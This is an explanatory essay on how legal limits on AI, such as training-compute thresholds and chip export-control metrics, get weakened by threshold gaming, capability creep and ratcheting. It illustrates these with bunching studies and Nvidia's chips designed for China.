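# Threshold gaming, capability creep and the raising of legal limits on AI

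## What legal limits on AI measure, and three ways they weaken

A legal limit on AI sets a level of power above which a developer or seller needs a licence, owes the state extra duties, or may not proceed. Such limits are recent. The United States restricted exports of fast AI chips in October 2022, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California passed a law in September 2025 on the most advanced models. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would ban superintelligence, broadly AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability. Such a ban needs a prohibition line, the boundary beyond which nobody may build AI.

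A well-placed legal limit on AI can later lose its effect. Companies may design products to fall just below it, the systems below it may become more capable, or the authorities may raise it. How easily each happens depends a good deal on what the limit measures.

### Why lawmakers settle for a proxy

Danger varies by degree, but a legal duty, such as filing a risk assessment, usually either applies to a company or doesn't. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule in which the regulator compares some quantity with a set value and treats whoever exceeds it differently. For example, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and accessible parts of children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead.

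Legal limits on lead are straightforward because the lead itself does the harm and a laboratory can measure it. Lawmakers worry that an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own or escape its developer's control, but there is no agreed way to measure those abilities. So they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that the law uses in place of something harder to measure.

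Timing also favors limits on computation, which a developer can estimate while still drawing up the budget for a training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, grants that regulating by capability would be more direct. But developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it or even released it, and by then someone may have used it for harm or stolen it.

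Bommasani and colleagues recommend asking when any candidate measure first becomes available, how hard it is to take, and whether outsiders can check it. To show why outside checks matter, they point to an earlier New York policy on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether the rules covered them, after which widespread "null compliance" followed.

Computation does well on the first two counts and worse on the third. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists its advantages: training needs large, power-hungry facilities that are hard to hide, governments can deny people the chips, and operations can be counted. But it also finds that no jurisdiction in its survey, which covers the EU, the US and the UK, has an independent technical means of verifying the figures that developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU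 leaders that likewise complains that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

The proxy also errs in both directions. According to a comment on the EU limit quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, many models have probably passed it, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reached frontier capabilities with less computation. Bommasani and colleagues add that training computation is a poor guide to how widely people will adopt a model, and that developers increasingly use computation when a model answers rather than when it learns. They conclude that regulators should not rely on training computation alone, and that it may work best as an easily applied first filter. That seems right for a law that triggers paperwork, since a developer caught by mistake only has to write some extra reports. It is much less comforting for a ban, where the threshold alone would decide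 which models are prohibited.

### Training runs, chips and words

Recent laws and proposals set three kinds of limits on AI, based on the computation used to train a model, the speed of chips or clusters of chips, or capabilities described in words.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand of them would take just under 12 days, and about 117 days to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips sit idle while data arrives or other chips finish their work.

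The EU AI Act uses the lower of those figures. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. Anyone who deploys such a model must publish a report on it, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

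A limit on hardware works further upstream, before anyone has trained anything. US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers, rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

For the H100, that gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. Multiplying by the bit length makes different chips comparable, because hardware can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A chip that did 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers would also score 15,840. The formula leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, though bandwidth matters greatly for running large models.

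The controls use such performance limits to define which AI chips sellers need a licence to ship to China. As Ansari observes, they also depend on someone being able to stop a buyer from combining many slower chips, and nothing in the controls provides for that. A limit on whole clusters addresses the problem more directly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required cloud companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second (roughly 100,000 H100s at the 16-bit rate) with networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

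The third kind of limit is defined in words rather than numbers. The AI Act uses both, but the words take priority. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, the legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. A provider whose model passes that figure may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission may designate a model that falls below it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, regards the Act's one-dimensional figures as a significant shift away from the technologically neutral approach its drafters started with.

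A legal definition in words can cover cases that a numerical threshold misses, but an official has to decide each one. The standard it sets can also change without an amendment. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever the best models improve. A definition tied to human ability would not rise in this way, though draft bans on superintelligence differ on how to define it.

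None of the existing limits forbids anyone to build a model. The amendments of July 2026 left the European figure unchanged, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules behind it took effect on 2 August. These powers include restricting a model's access to the market and fining its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's law also stands, and according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington think tank AEI, New York and Illinois are among the states that have since joined it. California's law may not last, because a US Senate draft that Stan described in September would override state AI laws (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The chip controls have been less stable, with BIS tightening them in October 2023 and Washington loosening them in 2025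 and 2026.

### One company, three ways past a limit

Suppose a country forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The law's stated purpose is to prevent anyone from building a model that can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The best evidence when parliament votes is that models gain this ability at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the limit leaves some margin. A company called Alder had been planning a coding model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

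Alder's lawyers notice that the law applies to each training run. The company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, closes the run, and then improves the same model in two further runs of equal size, which it registers as separate products. Each filing is accurate and each run is legal. The finished model has had all 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP of the original plan. This is threshold gaming: designing or classifying a product so that it falls just below a limit while keeping as much as possible of what the limit was meant to restrict. (SB 53 would catch this version of it, because California adds later training to the original total.)

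Now suppose that Alder makes no attempt to evade the limit. It trains a model in a single run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and a year later it trains a new one with the same amount. By then, researchers have found better methods and data, so a given result takes only a third of the computation it used to. Alder's new model is as capable as one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP when the law passed, well beyond the level that worried parliament. This is capability creep, the gradual growth in what permitted systems can do while the law stays the same.

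In the last version, Alder complains to the ministry instead of splitting its runs or waiting. It says that a neighbouring country allows 10^26 FLOP and that Alder's engineers are leaving. The ministry raises the limit to 3 × 10^25, and Alder trains the model it originally wanted. A year later, the ministry raises the limit to 10^26 in response to the same argument. Ratcheting is repeated movement in one direction, in this case upward, toward permitting more.

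A remedy for one version may do nothing for another, though people tend to confuse the three because the same capability ends up lawfully on the market in each. Parliament could stop the split runs with a better rule for what counts toward the total. That rule would have no effect in the version where Alder evades nothing, which would require a limit that falls over time or a direct test of what models can do. Neither measure helps if the ministry can raise the limit whenever a company complains loudly enough, because the weakness there is the power to amend.

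The processes also reinforce each other. Once capability creep has made ordinary products more dangerous than the limit was meant to allow, the old figure starts to look arbitrary, and a request to raise it seems like a routine update.

### When raising a limit is justified

Raising a limit sometimes just corrects it. If the ministry's own testers found that the original estimate was too cautious, and that models gain the ability to attack a power grid only at around 10^26 FLOP, raising the limit to 3 × 10^25 would free many harmless models and still keep out the dangerous ones. The ministry that gave way to Alder chose the same number without such evidence. The better test of whether the law has weakened is therefore whether the new limit still serves the purpose stated for the old one, because the size and direction of the change don't settle the question.

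Lawmakers state two kinds of purpose for these limits. A relative purpose is to single out the few most advanced models, whatever those can do. An absolute purpose is to catch any model that can do a particular kind of harm. Because developers keep using more computation, a limit with a relative purpose needs to rise. Belfield wrote in 2024 that compute thresholds were intended to rise over time for this reason, so that they would affect only a small number of frontier systems. A limit with an absolute purpose should, if anything, fall, because better methods let developers reach the same dangerous ability with less computation.

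The European dispute depends on this difference. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, while experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and adding a way for companies to rebut the classification. By the following April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update. If the threshold exists to pick out the leading models, raising it passes the test, whatever France and Germany's motives. If it exists to catch models that could do serious damage, the number above it may have grown only because there are more such models.

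The text of the Act can be read as supporting either higher or lower thresholds. It requires the Commission to amend them when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art", which suggests raising them, but its example of what might make this necessary is algorithmic improvement, which suggests lowering them. California's lawmakers were more open about the tension. In their findings, they call for legislation that tracks the frontier and spares smaller companies behind it. They also warn that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Raising the 10^26 threshold would fit the first finding as long as those models do not yet pose such a risk.

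The test is weak because a sufficiently vague purpose will justify almost any limit, and a legislature that wants a higher limit can rewrite the purpose at the same time. The new limit must therefore be compared with the purpose stated for the old one, and a government that has changed its aim should have to defend the change openly. The same test applies to a limit that nobody changes. In the invented country, the 10^25 limit stopped serving its purpose within a year, though parliament had not changed the law.

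## Why products are designed to sit just below a limit

A company whose best product would exceed a legal limit can apply for a licence or take on extra duties, or it can build a worse product that stays below the limit. When many companies choose the second option, the result is what economists call bunching, an excess of products, firms or people recorded just below a threshold. According to Kleven's review of the field, *Bunching* (2016), economists first studied it in taxation. Kleven distinguishes kinks, points beyond which each further step adds a larger burden than before, from notches, points where crossing adds a whole burden at once. Legal limits on AI are notches, because a developer that exceeds one by a single operation owes the full set of duties.

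### The cost of crossing and the cost of redesign

Suppose that a firm's most profitable product has performance x*, and that the law sets a limit at T. If the firm builds a product with performance x instead, its profit falls by

k(x* − x)²/2

where k reflects how costly it is to depart from the best design. Because the gap is squared, a small departure costs very little and a large one costs a great deal. Crossing the limit costs a fixed amount F, however far the product goes past it.

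A firm whose best product lies above T has two sensible options. It can build x* and pay F, or it can build exactly T and lose k(x* − T)²/2. Going lower than T would lose more profit for no benefit, and stopping somewhere between T and x* would mean paying F for an inferior product. So the firm moves down to the limit whenever k(x* − T)²/2 is less than F, which is the same as

x* − T < √(2F/k)

If T = 100, k = 2 and F = 400, the right-hand side is √400, or 20. A firm whose best product scores 110 would lose 100 by moving down to the limit and 400 by crossing it, so it builds a product that scores 100. At 120 the two losses are equal. At 130 the firm would lose 900 by moving down, so it crosses the limit and loses 400 instead. Every firm whose best product lies between 100 and 120 therefore builds exactly 100, which leaves a gap in the market between those scores.

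When crossing the limit costs more, more firms move down to it, though not in proportion. If F rises fourfold to 1,600, the range above the limit from which firms move down only doubles, so it now includes firms whose best products would score up to 140. A ban makes F unlimited, so every law-abiding firm above the line moves down to it, whether its best product would have scored 105 or 300, unless a product at 100 isn't worth selling. These firms can no longer win customers by offering more of what the law measures, so they compete on price and on whatever the law does not measure.

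### Japanese cars that gained weight

Car design offers unusually clean evidence of this behaviour. In Japan, the required fuel economy falls in steps as cars get heavier, so a slightly heavier car can qualify for an easier target. Carmakers therefore benefit from placing a car just above each weight threshold instead of just below it, but the incentive is the same. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined government data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013.

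Ito and Sallee sorted the cars into 10-kilogram bins and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each bin, leaving out the bins where the target changed. The curve estimates how many cars would have had each weight without the steps, and any surplus over it at a step is the bunching. Because the surplus cars would otherwise have had other weights, they then raised the curve below each step until the total matched the real number of cars.

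At 1,520 kilograms, where the target dropped from 13 to 10.5 kilometres per litre, the 2001–2008 data contain almost four times as many entries as the curve implied, an excess of 285. Across the market, carmakers had made an estimated 10% of models heavier to reach a step, by 110 kilograms on average. In 2009 the government introduced a schedule with different steps, and the spikes moved to the new weights. That shift is hard to explain if carmakers simply preferred certain weights.

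Ito and Sallee also followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012, when the government began subsidising individual models that met the new standard. Most of the cars that became eligible only just met it, with better fuel economy and more weight. The exception was the very small "kei" cars, whose target hardly varied with weight. Those that won the subsidy generally improved their fuel economy and got slightly lighter. The comparison isn't perfect, because people who buy very small cars may care more about fuel, but the result is what one would expect if the steps were causing the weight gain.

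Ito and Sallee estimated the cost of these redesigns by assuming, as in the model above, that losses grow with the square of the distance from the preferred design, but they let both weight and fuel economy vary. The rule was meant to save fuel, but it rewarded carmakers for adding weight, which increases fuel use. The extra weight also harmed other people, since heavier cars are more dangerous to pedestrians and to anyone in another vehicle. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated this safety cost at $1 billion a year, with each year's new cars causing an extra 103 deaths over their lifetimes.

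### French firms that reported 49 employees

The number of people a firm employs is less clear-cut than a car's weight, which is a physical fact. In the best-known case of bunching in labour law, the bunching depended heavily on who counted the employees.

In the years that the main studies cover, French firms took on several obligations at 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme. (France has since merged works councils with other staff bodies.) Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records from 1995 to 2007. Normally, the number of firms falls with size along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. In the French records, the line bulges just below 50, dips just above it and then continues at a lower level. In their model, much as in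 the arithmetic above, some firms that would otherwise have grown a little past 49 employees stay there because the extra workers wouldn't cover the cost of the obligations. They calculated from the shape of the whole line that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Because French wages do not fall easily to absorb such a cost, they put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP.

*Size-dependent regulations* (Gourio and Roys, 2014) fitted a different model to the break in firm sizes. In this model, the rules were equivalent to a one-off cost of about one employee's annual salary plus a payroll tax of 0.04%, and removing the rules would raise output per worker by just under 0.3%. So estimates of the damage already differed by roughly a factor of ten before anyone challenged the data.

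That challenge came from Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*. Employers themselves report the headcount in the tax records. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated it, using the same definition, from social-security records, which list every employee's job, and the spike at 49 vanished. When they compared the two figures firm by firm, about half of firms had reported fewer employees than the payroll showed, and near the threshold the share rose to about 70%. The share understating by exactly one employee jumped among firms with 50, the share understating by exactly two jumped among firms with 51, and so on. Careless counting would not produce errors that land so often on 49. Traces of the pattern remained among firms more than 20 employees over the line.

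Employers risked very little by reporting a false headcount, because the tax authorities generally neither used nor checked it. Doing so helped them because other people relied on the figure. A trade union looking for firms that ought to have a works council usually had only the published headcount to go by, as Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) explain in the policy brief *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount reached 50. There was no such jump when the reconstructed workforce reached 50, although the legal requirement depended on the real workforce.

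Garicano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They reported that a break also appeared in payroll data, though less clearly, and that their cost estimate came mainly from the lower level of the line beyond 50, so it did not depend on a spike. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l'approche des seuils d'effectif ?*, a study for the French government's strategy agency, found 1,213 firms with 49 employees in the 2018 tax returns and only 537 with 50. The social-security data for the same year showed no marked pile-up, but there were modestly more firms with between 30 and 50 employees than the expected straight line would predict, and those firms grew slightly more slowly. The threshold probably does hold some firms back, but most of the spike in the tax data came from how firms reported their headcount.

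### What a spike leaves out

Even with sound measurements, we can't tell from the size of a spike alone how readily firms change their products. Suppose that 40 products sit at exactly 100 in the earlier example, with F still at 400. If the firms' best products were spread evenly, with two at each point of performance, those 40 came from the 20 points above the limit, and k is 2. If there were four at each point, they came from only 10 points, and k is 8. The spike is the same size in both cases, but redesign is four times as costly in the second.

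Nobody can settle the matter by looking at the data, because the firms that moved never built the products they would have preferred. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021) makes this point about incomes, where the spread of people's underlying circumstances is unknown over the range from which the bunching came. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, proved that the amount of bunching carries no information about how strongly people respond to tax without some assumption about that spread. Researchers usually assume that the spread is smooth and extend it from either side. This is reasonable for thousands of cars, but it would be much less reliable for a few dozen AI models. Some products may also have sat at the line anyway, perhaps because it is a round number or an industry standard. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*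 (2026) analyses how such products limit what anyone can infer when the data cannot separate them from those that moved.

A limit can also have large effects with little visible bunching. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied a Finnish rule, in force from 1973 to 2009, under which firms with annual capital depreciation above €50,500 paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher. They estimate that the rule reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and that the shortfall extended to firms with more than eight times that depreciation, so a study of only the firms near €50,500 would have missed most of it. The shortfall builds up and spreads because a firm that holds back one year starts the next year smaller. Using only data from before the rule was abolished, they predicted the distribution of firms without it, and the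 prediction closely matched what happened afterwards.

A spike is good evidence that somebody is responding to the limit, but a regulator needs other records to find out whether they changed the product or only the form. Following the same products through a rule change, as Ito and Sallee did, is far more informative than a single snapshot.

### When bunching defeats the rule

When products crowd just below a limit, it can mean that the limit works. If a toymaker cuts the lead in a toy from 130 parts per million to 99, just under the American limit of 100, it has removed some of the metal that poisons children, whatever its motive. But the toy might be no safer if the company replaced the lead with another toxic metal that the law didn't restrict.

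The harm therefore depends on how closely the measured quantity tracks the danger once firms start designing around the limit. Suppose that a chip's danger is the sum of its measured speed and some unmeasured quality, such as memory bandwidth. A firm's best chip scores 130 on speed and 20 on the unmeasured quality, for a total of 150. A ban on speeds above 100 reduces the total to 120 if the unmeasured quality stays the same. But if the firm can raise that quality to 50, the total is back at 150 and the chip is legal. Real qualities do not simply add up, and more bandwidth may do little for a task that needs raw speed. The harm depends on whether the unmeasured quality can substitute for the measured one in the use that worried lawmakers, and whether firms can supply it cheaply. The dispute over Nvidia's H20, an AI chip designed for China, is largely about these two questions.

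A proxy that tracked danger accurately before the law passed may stop doing so afterwards. For example, fast chips may always have had high bandwidth too, because customers wanted both, so either figure would have served as a warning. Once the law limits only speed, designers have a reason to make slower chips with high bandwidth, and past data will make speed look like a better proxy than it is.

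Misreporting is an easier way to get the same result, since it changes the official figure without reducing the danger. The French employers could misreport because nobody with an interest in the true number could easily check it. AI regulators face the same problem wherever they rely on developers' own figures for training compute.

Crowding near a limit is also a problem in itself when the danger adds up across products. Lawmakers might accept a limit of 100 because most products on the market score about 70, then find that many firms have moved up to 100 as a safe legal target, or that buyers are combining large numbers of products that each score 100. Each product is within the limit, but the total danger may be well beyond what anyone had in mind.

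Raising the penalty does not solve the problem of substitution, and it can strengthen the incentive to substitute. In the worked example with F at 400, no firm would spend more than 400 on finding a way around the limit, because it could cross the limit for that amount. A ban removes that option. A firm whose best product would have scored 105 then loses only 25 in profit by moving down to 100, so it has little reason to look for a substitute. But a firm that would have built 300 loses 40,000, and could justify spending almost that much to recover the lost performance in a form the law does not count.

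## Nvidia's chips for China and the US rules they were built to fit

The US government restricted which AI chips could be sold to China three times between 2022 and 2025, using a different measure each time. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, responded to the October 2022 and October 2023 limits with new chips that fell just outside them. It had good reason to keep selling there, since China and Hong Kong still brought in $17.1 billion, about 13% of its revenue, in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, according to Quartz.

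### The October 2022 rule and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to ship a chip to China if the chip met both of these conditions:

- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all inputs and outputs in both directions but leaving out traffic to and from working memory;
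- its speed multiplied by bit length, the figure that BIS later named TPP, came to 4800 or more.

BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed an exceptional case. Its stated aim was to stop China from using advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance.

Both figures seem to come from the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020. It does 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had in effect banned the A100 and anything better.

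The communication test made sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, so a chip with slow links spends part of its time waiting. But the control applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by making a chip that met only one.

Nvidia made the A800 by keeping the A100's processing speed and reducing the bandwidth of its links to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still delivered 312 trillion operations per second, according to Lenovo Press, so its score remained above 4800. A company spokesperson said that the chip met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it", eeNews Europe reported in *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The second phrase refers to the rule's wording, which covers chips that can be programmed to reach the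 forbidden rate as well as chips that already reach it. Nvidia said that production had begun in the third quarter of 2022, so it had a substitute ready almost as soon as the rule took effect.

Nvidia then slowed the links on the much faster H100 in the same way, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400, to make a Chinese version called the H800. The H800 was also slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use in simulations, but it kept the H100's speed on the shorter numbers that matter for AI. Its TPP was therefore about 15,840, more than three times the supposed limit, which was allowed because the 2022 rule set no speed limit for chips with slow enough links.

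In a simple model of bunching, firms stop exactly at the limit, but Nvidia stopped at 400 when the limit was 600. One likely reason is that the limit applied to all of a chip's connections combined, while the 400 figure covers only NVLink, Nvidia's own link between chips.

### What DeepSeek trained on the H800

The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. One buyer, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

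*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's engineers worked around the H800's slow links. Large models are often trained by splitting each calculation across several chips, which then have to exchange results at every layer of the model. This was too slow on H800s, so the engineers avoided it during training. Instead, they gave different layers to different groups of chips, so that a group had to pass on data only when it had finished its own layers. V3 also contains "experts", sub-networks of which only a few work on any one piece of text, and DeepSeek spread these over 64 chips in eight servers. This creates a lot of traffic between servers, and each server had eight fast network cards to carry it. The engineers also scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. According to the technical report, this schedule can hide the main communication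 delays completely.

DeepSeek also used H800s to run its models for users after training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how the company served V3 and its reasoning model R1, with groups of 32 chips to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers.

The slower links certainly made extra engineering work for DeepSeek, but it is hard to say how much they held it back overall, because it did not train V3 a second time on H100s for comparison. IFP, which wants tighter controls, quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money, and argues that Chinese firms would have moved faster with full access. That is plausible, but it is an argument about the banned chips. The chips DeepSeek could buy were enough to train a model that alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington in early 2025.

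### The October 2023 rule and performance density

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) wrote that it had learned of chips outside the controls with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside. It removed the transfer-rate test, so a total processing performance (TPP) of 4800 was enough to bring a chip under the control. BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the transfer rate, but the text of the new control contains no such test. The change ended Nvidia's sales of the A800 and the H800 to China.

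A limit on speed alone would have invited another workaround, since a buyer could replace one chip rated at 4800 with three rated at 1600. BIS therefore added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only processing dies made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Suppose a chip has a TPP of 4,800 and a die of 800 square millimetres. Its density is 4,800 divided by 800, or 6. If the designer divides it into three smaller chips, each has a TPP of 1,600 and about 267 square millimetres of silicon, so the density is still 6, above the rule's highest density limit of 5.92. The A100's density is about 6.04, so BIS had again set a limit just below that chip's value.

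For data-centre chips bound for China, the limits work like this:

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needs |
|---|---|---|
| 4800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1600 to below 4800 | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2400 to below 4800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |
| 1600 to below 2400 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notice to BIS before export |
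| Anything lower | | No licence or notice under this control |

A seller that gives notice waits 25 days while BIS and other agencies decide whether to object. BIS set looser rules for chips that the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Under this control, sellers of those chips had to do nothing if the TPP was below 4800, and only had to give notice if it was higher. This made a company's marketing part of the legal test, although the rule still covered gaming chips that were fast enough. Nvidia (2023) listed the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, among the affected products in a securities filing on 17 October.

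BIS had planned to give companies 30 days before the rule applied. Fortune (2023) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia was trying to use that time to deliver 2024 orders early. But on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the controls on data-centre chips with a TPP of 4800 or more applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023).

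### How the H20, L20 and L2 fitted

The table leaves three openings for a seller of data-centre chips. A chip's TPP can be below 1600, whatever its density. It can be between 1600 and 2400 if the density is below 3.2, or between 2400 and 4800 if the density is below 1.6. The last option is of little practical use because even a chip with a TPP of 2400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, almost twice as much as an H100.

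Nvidia designed three chips for China to fit within the US rule. The L2 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,540, just below the 1,600 threshold. The L20 and H20 exceed that threshold, with TPPs of about 1,910 and 2,370, but their performance densities of about 3.1 and 2.9 are below the limit of 3.2. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. When the paper was published on 9 November, 23 days after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia already had samples and planned to start mass production within a month.

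| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,840 | about 2,370 |
| Performance density | about 19.5 | about 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed on a die of the same size. The large die helped it qualify for export because performance density is speed divided by die area, so little-used silicon lowers the figure. BIS introduced the measure to stop buyers from combining many small chips, but it also made idle silicon useful in large chips, much as Japan's stepped fuel-economy standards made extra weight useful to carmakers.

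The last two rows of the table show what the 2023 rule did not limit. It dropped the earlier rule's communication test, so Nvidia could give the H20 the full-speed links that it had removed from the H800. Neither rule limited memory bandwidth, which is higher on the H20 than on the H100.

### Why the slower chip can write faster

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch from memory the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. The chip then does only about one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

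A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights fills 70 gigabytes, all of which the chip must read to generate each token. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so this takes it about 21 milliseconds. Each token also requires 140 billion operations, which the H100 could finish in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. The H20 takes nearly seven times as long to do the arithmetic, about half a millisecond, but it reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds. The H100 therefore produces about 48 tokens per second and the H20 about 57.

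That is a lead of 19%, close to the figures cited in the debate. Patel and colleagues put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running large language models, and IFP puts it 20% ahead.

The H20's lead depends on the workload. A data centre usually serves many users at once, and a chip can read the weights once for the whole group. Each extra user therefore adds arithmetic but no time reading the weights. In this example, the H20 loses its lead at about 44 simultaneous users, when its arithmetic starts to take longer than the H100 needs to read the weights. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip also has to fetch a record of each one from memory.

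In training, by contrast, the chip works on a great many tokens together, so arithmetic speed is the bottleneck and the H100 is far ahead. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that training needs both computing speed and memory bandwidth, but that bandwidth often matters more for inference, which means running a finished model.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

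On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS had stopped limiting interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

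Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, and the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter before the requirement arrived, according to Nvidia (2025).

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. IFP had made a similar argument shortly before Nvidia disclosed the requirement. A separate rule already banned exporting chips for use in a supercomputer in China, and IFP calculated that a cluster would count as one at about 2,700 H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered around 1.3 million H20s. To comply, the companies would have had to spread the chips over roughly 500 separate data centres, which IFP thought very unlikely. On this view, the H20 was within the limits on chips, but many of the sales were probably illegal because of how the buyers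 would use the chips. IFP thought the same of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

In December 2024, BIS had restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI chips, but only when it was sold separately. IFP also pointed out that the same memory could still go to China attached to an H20, and proposed either closing that exception or making memory bandwidth a third measure alongside TPP and performance density.

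The government's actual rule was looser than either. It defined the limit by reference to the H20 instead of announcing a figure in gigabytes per second, so a rival designer would need to know the H20's specifications to find the limit. The words "or combination thereof" leave it unclear how much of one kind of bandwidth makes up for a lack of the other. That vagueness might deter a company from designing right up to the limit. But a chip with clearly less of both would presumably still be legal, and a designer could start again from there. Nobody learned whether Nvidia would do so, because Washington reversed its position on the H20 within months.

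### A drafting error or a measure that went out of date

Nobody seriously disputes that Nvidia designed these chips around the rules, but people disagree about whether it deserves blame for doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 as a product the company "explicitly designed to comply" with earlier limits.

Nvidia defends the chip as it defended the A800, by saying that the government published a clear test and the product met it. This defence has considerable merit. A chip with a TPP of 2,370 complies with a limit of 2,400, and the H20 gave up 85% of the H100's computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security took much the same view, treating it as the agency's job to change the rules if they let dangerous products through. When a commenter on the 2022 rule suggested that companies' compliance departments made further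 controls unnecessary, the agency replied that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

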